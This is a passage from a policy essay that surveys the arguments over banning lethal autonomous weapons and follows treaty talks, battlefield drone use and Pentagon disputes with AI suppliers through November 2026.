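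Human Rights Watch argues that armies can get most of the benefits of autonomous weapons in other ways. Remote-controlled drones already keep soldiers out of danger, and weapons that leave the decision to a person can aim just as precisely. Two benefits are harder to replace: fighting faster than people can react, and continuing to fight after losing contact with an operator. On these, Human Rights Watch mostly warns that fast machines could escalate a conflict before anyone understood what was happening, and that a machine out of contact might choose badly with nobody able to stop it. Both warnings are reasonable, but neither provides another way to hit a target when a commander's radio link has failed.

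The better reply is that the advantage from autonomous weapons would not last. Once rivals had copied them, every country would face the same threat and would have paid for an arms race. Gubrud wanted a ban for this reason, and feared that networks of opposing machines could start a war by accident. This is a strong reason for all the major powers to accept a ban together, but it gives none of them a reason to go first. The argument therefore depends on verification, which supporters have not yet worked out.

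Supporters have a more convincing answer to the claim that existing law is enough. The law of war mainly governs how armies use weapons, while a treaty could also stop states from developing and producing them. States are supposed to review new weapons for legality, but in 2016 Human Rights Watch knew of fewer than 30 that had a procedure for this, and of none that had stopped developing a weapon because the weapon failed a review. Under existing law, other states largely have to trust each government's private judgement of its own weapons.

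Anderson and Waxman fear that a ban would rule out weapons that might save civilians. Human Rights Watch replies that armies would not use such weapons only where they posed little risk to civilians. Defenders of cluster munitions used to describe attacks on lone military targets in empty deserts, but armies fired the munitions into populated areas in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. Human Rights Watch also doubts that a machine could ever reliably recognise a soldier who is trying to surrender. That argument gets weaker as AI improves, but better recognition would not answer the objection that nobody might be responsible for an unlawful killing. If a weapon does something that neither its programmer nor its commander intended or could have foreseen, a court may be unable to convict anyone.

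### Banning some weapons and restricting the rest

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the law of war, took a middle position in May 2021. It recommended legally binding rules that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The ban would cover weapons whose effects their users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and weapons that target people. Armies could use other autonomous weapons only against things that are military by nature, such as tanks or radars, and only where civilians are not present. They would have to limit how long each weapon operates, over what area and on what scale, and a person would have to supervise it and be able to switch it off in time.

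The ICRC's approach largely avoids the problem of defining autonomy. Its definition can be broad because a weapon that meets it may still be legal. Phalanx guns could stay in service, as could Israel's radar-attacking Harpy drone if its users kept to the limits. Armies would also have less reason to reject the limits, since they could keep many of the weapons they want most, including those that hunt ships and armoured vehicles.

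States would still have to agree on how predictable a weapon must be, which is hard to judge for software that has learned from examples. They would also have to decide what counts as targeting people, since an attack on a tank can kill its crew. Anderson and Waxman's argument would still apply, though more narrowly, because the rule would forbid an autonomous weapon to attack soldiers even if it made fewer mistakes than people do.

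Human Rights Watch's 2016 case against regulation also applies to this plan. Once an army has autonomous weapons, it will be tempted to use them outside the permitted areas if it is losing a war, and repressive governments or armed groups may get hold of them and remove the restrictions.

Banning only autonomous weapons that target people would not make verification easier. Inspectors who found an autonomous weapon would have to learn what it was programmed to attack before they could call it illegal, and an army could later retrain a weapon that recognised vehicles to recognise people. Investigators would have a better chance after an attack, since bodies in a place with no military equipment would suggest that the weapon had targeted people. They would still have to show that no operator had chosen the targets.

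## What states and armed forces have done since 2017

Nine years after Simonite's article, no treaty bans or restricts autonomous weapons. Many more governments want binding rules than in 2017, but most want to prohibit some of these weapons and regulate the rest. In June 2026 the ICRC wrote that it was asking states only to keep armies from using the worst autonomous weapons, not to outlaw all of them. So the talks have moved away from the outright ban that Simonite called impractical.

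### Whether the military powers will accept a treaty

The experts held their first session in November 2017, after the unpaid dues had forced the cancellation of the August one. Over the next few years the CCW produced little beyond eleven non-binding guiding principles, which its members endorsed in 2019. By 2021, Article 36, the British non-profit that coined "meaningful human control", was losing patience. In *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, it urged that year's Review Conference, which the CCW holds every five years, to start negotiations, and said states should begin them independently if the conference did not. The conference extended the discussions instead.

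In 2023 CCW members gave the experts a mandate to draft the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Governments that opposed a treaty could therefore help draft its possible contents without conceding that there would be one.

Support for binding rules has grown since 2017. Automated Decision Research, which monitors governments' positions for the campaign, counts 130 states that have backed a legally binding instrument, whereas 19 had endorsed a ban by 2017. The figures are not directly comparable, because a government can want binding rules and still expect to keep most of its autonomous weapons. By a stricter count, 76 states were ready by September 2026 to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, including a majority of the CCW's members (70 of 128). Support was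 weaker among the 26 states that spoke most often at the experts' session in March 2026, of which 13 favoured a binding instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position.

The UN General Assembly, where no single state can block a resolution, has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The first resolution passed by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). In December 2025 the Assembly adopted another, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), by 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions. The latest won 163 votes in October 2026 in the First Committee, which votes on disarmament resolutions before the full Assembly does, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. A yes vote commits a government to little, however. The 2025 resolution called on the CCW to complete its elements "with a view to future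 negotiations", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), so a state could vote for it without promising to join any negotiations or treaty.

The Review Conference of 16 to 21 November 2026 was the majority's best chance so far to turn those votes into negotiations. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the CCW start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. On 22 October, 50 states had already called for a strict negotiating mandate. According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Guardian, they wanted the experts to meet for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft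 protocol that year.

France and Germany were among the 50, but Britain was not. France's support is more surprising than Germany's because in 2017 France wanted the experts to concentrate on sharing good practice. France has nuclear weapons and a large arms industry, so the critics' claim that military powers will not accept binding rules is too broad. But France had agreed only to negotiate, and it could still insist on terms that did not affect its own plans.

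The United States wanted a five-year mandate to work on a non-binding agreement, according to *Reuters* (2026), a summary of the agency's reporting in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Russia had not published a position but had opposed earlier proposals for a binding agreement. Both governments, along with Israel, argued that existing humanitarian law was enough. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states supporting a binding agreement in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) put the number at around 100.

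Ninety-eight votes would have been enough to win in the General Assembly, but the CCW decides by consensus, so the majority had to keep removing words until nobody objected. A member can also object at any stage, even before substantive discussion begins. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, says that Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak (quoted in Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). The conference never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and delegates spent the week in informal meetings.

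After 4 a.m. on the Saturday, states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Some countries had refused the word "negotiate", and Rauf adds that Russia insisted on dropping "prohibitions and restrictions". The word "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty. The General Assembly used it in 2019 when it set up the committee that wrote the UN convention on cybercrime, adopted in 2024. But that committee's mandate was for a convention, while the CCW's new mandate is only for an instrument, which could turn out to be a political declaration.

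The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate for negotiations. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, called the result a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. It was one in that the process survived. Critics who predicted that the leading military powers would not accept binding rules have so far been right about the United States and Russia, which were able to stop other states from starting work on a treaty.

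### What a treaty outside the CCW would change

Supporters can write a treaty elsewhere without those two governments' permission. Rauf thinks the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to do so if the CCW remains blocked. He compares this to the Oslo Process, the separate talks that produced the cluster munitions treaty. The General Assembly is another possible route. In 2016 it voted to open negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The following year 122 states adopted the text, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined.

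Outside the CCW, supporters could outvote objectors and finish sooner. They could also admit states that don't belong to the CCW and include a prohibition that the United States and Russia would never let through, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

States that negotiated a treaty outside the CCW would lose the participation of the armies that matter most, though this loss may be smaller than it seems. CCW members choose which of its protocols to join, so the United States could let a protocol on autonomous weapons pass and then stay out of it. Consensus mainly gives the great powers influence over the drafting, which makes them more likely to join later but also makes the text more likely to require little of them. A treaty written without them would put more pressure on their allies. France and Germany would have to decide whether to accept limits that the United States,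 NATO's strongest member, rejects, while Russia also stays outside the treaty. The states that left the landmine treaty faced a similar choice and put their defence against Russia first.

### Whether states can agree on what to prohibit

Diplomats have made more progress on a definition than the critics expected. On 5 September 2026, experts agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Only a day earlier, Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) had reported that US and Russian resistance might prevent any agreement. All 128 CCW states then accepted the text, which The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) described as non-binding. That is probably why they could accept it.

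The text developed from a draft that the Dutch chair had revised from session to session since 2024. Early versions described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and attack it without an operator's intervention in those tasks. This is close to the definition in the Yale Law Journal article. The early versions also had roughly the two-part structure that the ICRC wanted. States would not use weapons that could not comply with the law of war, and they would keep human judgement and control over the others, for example by limiting an operation's targets, area and duration.

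As with the ICRC's proposal, governments can accept such a broad description because a weapon that fits it may still be legal, whereas a total ban would outlaw every weapon that fits it.

States still disagree about which weapons to forbid. Thöni said in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that the next two years of talks should work out which weapons humanitarian law can forbid and which it can only regulate. If the ban covers only weapons that no army could ever use lawfully, it will repeat existing law, and the United States and Russia could accept it without giving anything up. The ICRC and the campaigners want a broader ban that includes autonomous weapons aimed at people.

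In 2018 China told the experts that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. It then described these weapons as ones that nobody could stop once they had started and that would learn and expand their own abilities beyond what people expected. Hardly any commander would want such a weapon. Like Britain's old definition, China's would allow a government to vote for a ban and keep every system it was building.

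Automated Decision Research counted 76 states that backed the draft, but they were endorsing versions that circulated between May 2025 and 31 August 2026, before the final week of bargaining. The figure therefore does not measure support for the text that all 128 states accepted. States have now agreed on a description, but they did so when it had no consequences. Governments may well reopen the question if a treaty would use the same words to take weapons away from them.

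### Whether armed forces have held back

Because no treaty banning autonomous weapons has been in force, the years since 2017 show only how armies act when they are free to choose, not whether states could enforce a ban.

Reports seem to conflict on whether autonomous weapons are already in use. Experts cited by Al-Monitor (2026) in August said nobody had confirmed any use of fully autonomous weapons to target people directly. Activists told ABC News in November that armed drones able to strike independently had already been deployed in a few instances, though not widely. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) states flatly that countries are already using weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention.

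All three statements can be true. The last would hold even if it referred only to missile defences and radar-hunting drones, which attack objects. The first is about people and is limited to confirmed cases. The remains of a drone rarely reveal whether a person chose its target, so the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that armies have held back.

The best-known possible case comes from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces with weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone, had pursued retreating fighters there the year before. Article 36 quotes the panel's finding that the weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". This is good evidence that an army had such a weapon in the field, but the panel did not establish that a drone had selected and killed anyone on its own.

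Ukraine has had by far the largest drone war, but people fly most of the drones by remote control. A pilot watches the video, picks a soldier or vehicle and steers the drone into it. It is easy to overstate how autonomous these drones are. Deen, for example, begins by describing the drones in Ukraine, Sudan and other wars as autonomous weapons, and later quotes the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who credits drones with most of a year's casualties in Ukraine.

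Jamming gives both armies a strong reason to change this. When the enemy drowns out the radio signal, the pilot loses control of the drone, often in the last few hundred metres. One remedy is software that lets the drone follow a target without a signal once the pilot has marked it on the screen. Like a homing torpedo, such a drone isn't an autonomous weapon under the usual definition, but it becomes one if engineers let the software search an area and choose the target.

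Both armies also fly drones that unwind a thin fibre-optic cable behind them, which keeps the pilot in control because radio jamming can't affect the cable. This partly answers the critics' point that an army that loses contact with its weapons has to let them decide. But the drones can fly only as far as the cable reaches, and the cable can snag or break, so this method doesn't help with long-range attacks or large swarms.

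In other systems, AI selects people as targets and an officer makes the final decision. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that intelligence officers in Gaza had often spent about 20 seconds on each person that a program called Lavender marked as a suspected militant before authorising a strike. The Israeli military replied that the program was a database and that analysts checked its information independently. Lavender did not fire anything, so it falls outside most definitions of an autonomous weapon. If +972's account is right, an army can have a person approve every attack and still let a machine make most of the decision, which a treaty requiring only human approval would permit.

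In a joint statement in August 2026, the head of the UN and the president of the ICRC warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (The Irish Times, 2026). They treated machines that target people autonomously as a danger still to come, which is a fair description on the public evidence. Armies have adopted almost everything short of such machines, and it is hard to know whether they have held back on principle or because the software is unreliable.

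### The Pentagon, Anthropic and the people who signed the letters

The United States is preparing to use far more autonomy. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon under Hegseth plans Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for robotic and AI-enabled warfare on 30 September 2026, and the Pentagon plans to establish it formally by October 2027. People may still choose the targets for many of the machines the Pentagon buys, but a government that sets up a command for these systems is unlikely to accept early limits on them.

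The Pentagon has also resisted limits from its suppliers. In July 2025 it hired Google, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and Anthropic to develop AI for national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Anthropic later sought assurances that the military would not use its AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems.

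A federal court in California ruled in August 2026 that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. Anthropic then asked the full appeals court for a rehearing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

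The dispute shows that the government wanted to keep the option of using Claude to select targets and fire, and would punish a supplier that tried to remove that option by contract. It does not prove that the Pentagon has used Claude this way or plans to. A supplier's conditions are a poor substitute for a treaty, since a government can turn to another supplier that doesn't set any.

Some of the people who signed the open letters against autonomous weapons have moved closer to military work. Musk, who signed both letters, is one of three leaders of Project Meridian, a 120-day Pentagon study of future warfare that Hegseth announced alongside the new command. Another is Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril. Turse (2026), in *Pete Hegseth’s Military of the Future*, criticised the arrangement for inviting conflicts of interest. In February 2025, Google dropped its promise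 not to build AI for weapons. Demis Hassabis, who heads its DeepMind laboratory and signed the researchers' 2015 letter, co-wrote the post explaining the change.

The letters asked governments to act and did not commit their signatories to anything. But both men also signed the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), which committed them not to take part in or support the development or use of such weapons. Leading a study or changing a company's policy does not in itself break that pledge, though it fits badly with it. Thousands of others signed the letters, and some of the organisers have not changed their minds. Max Tegmark, who helped organise the 2015 letter, complained after the November conference that states had decided it was enough "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".
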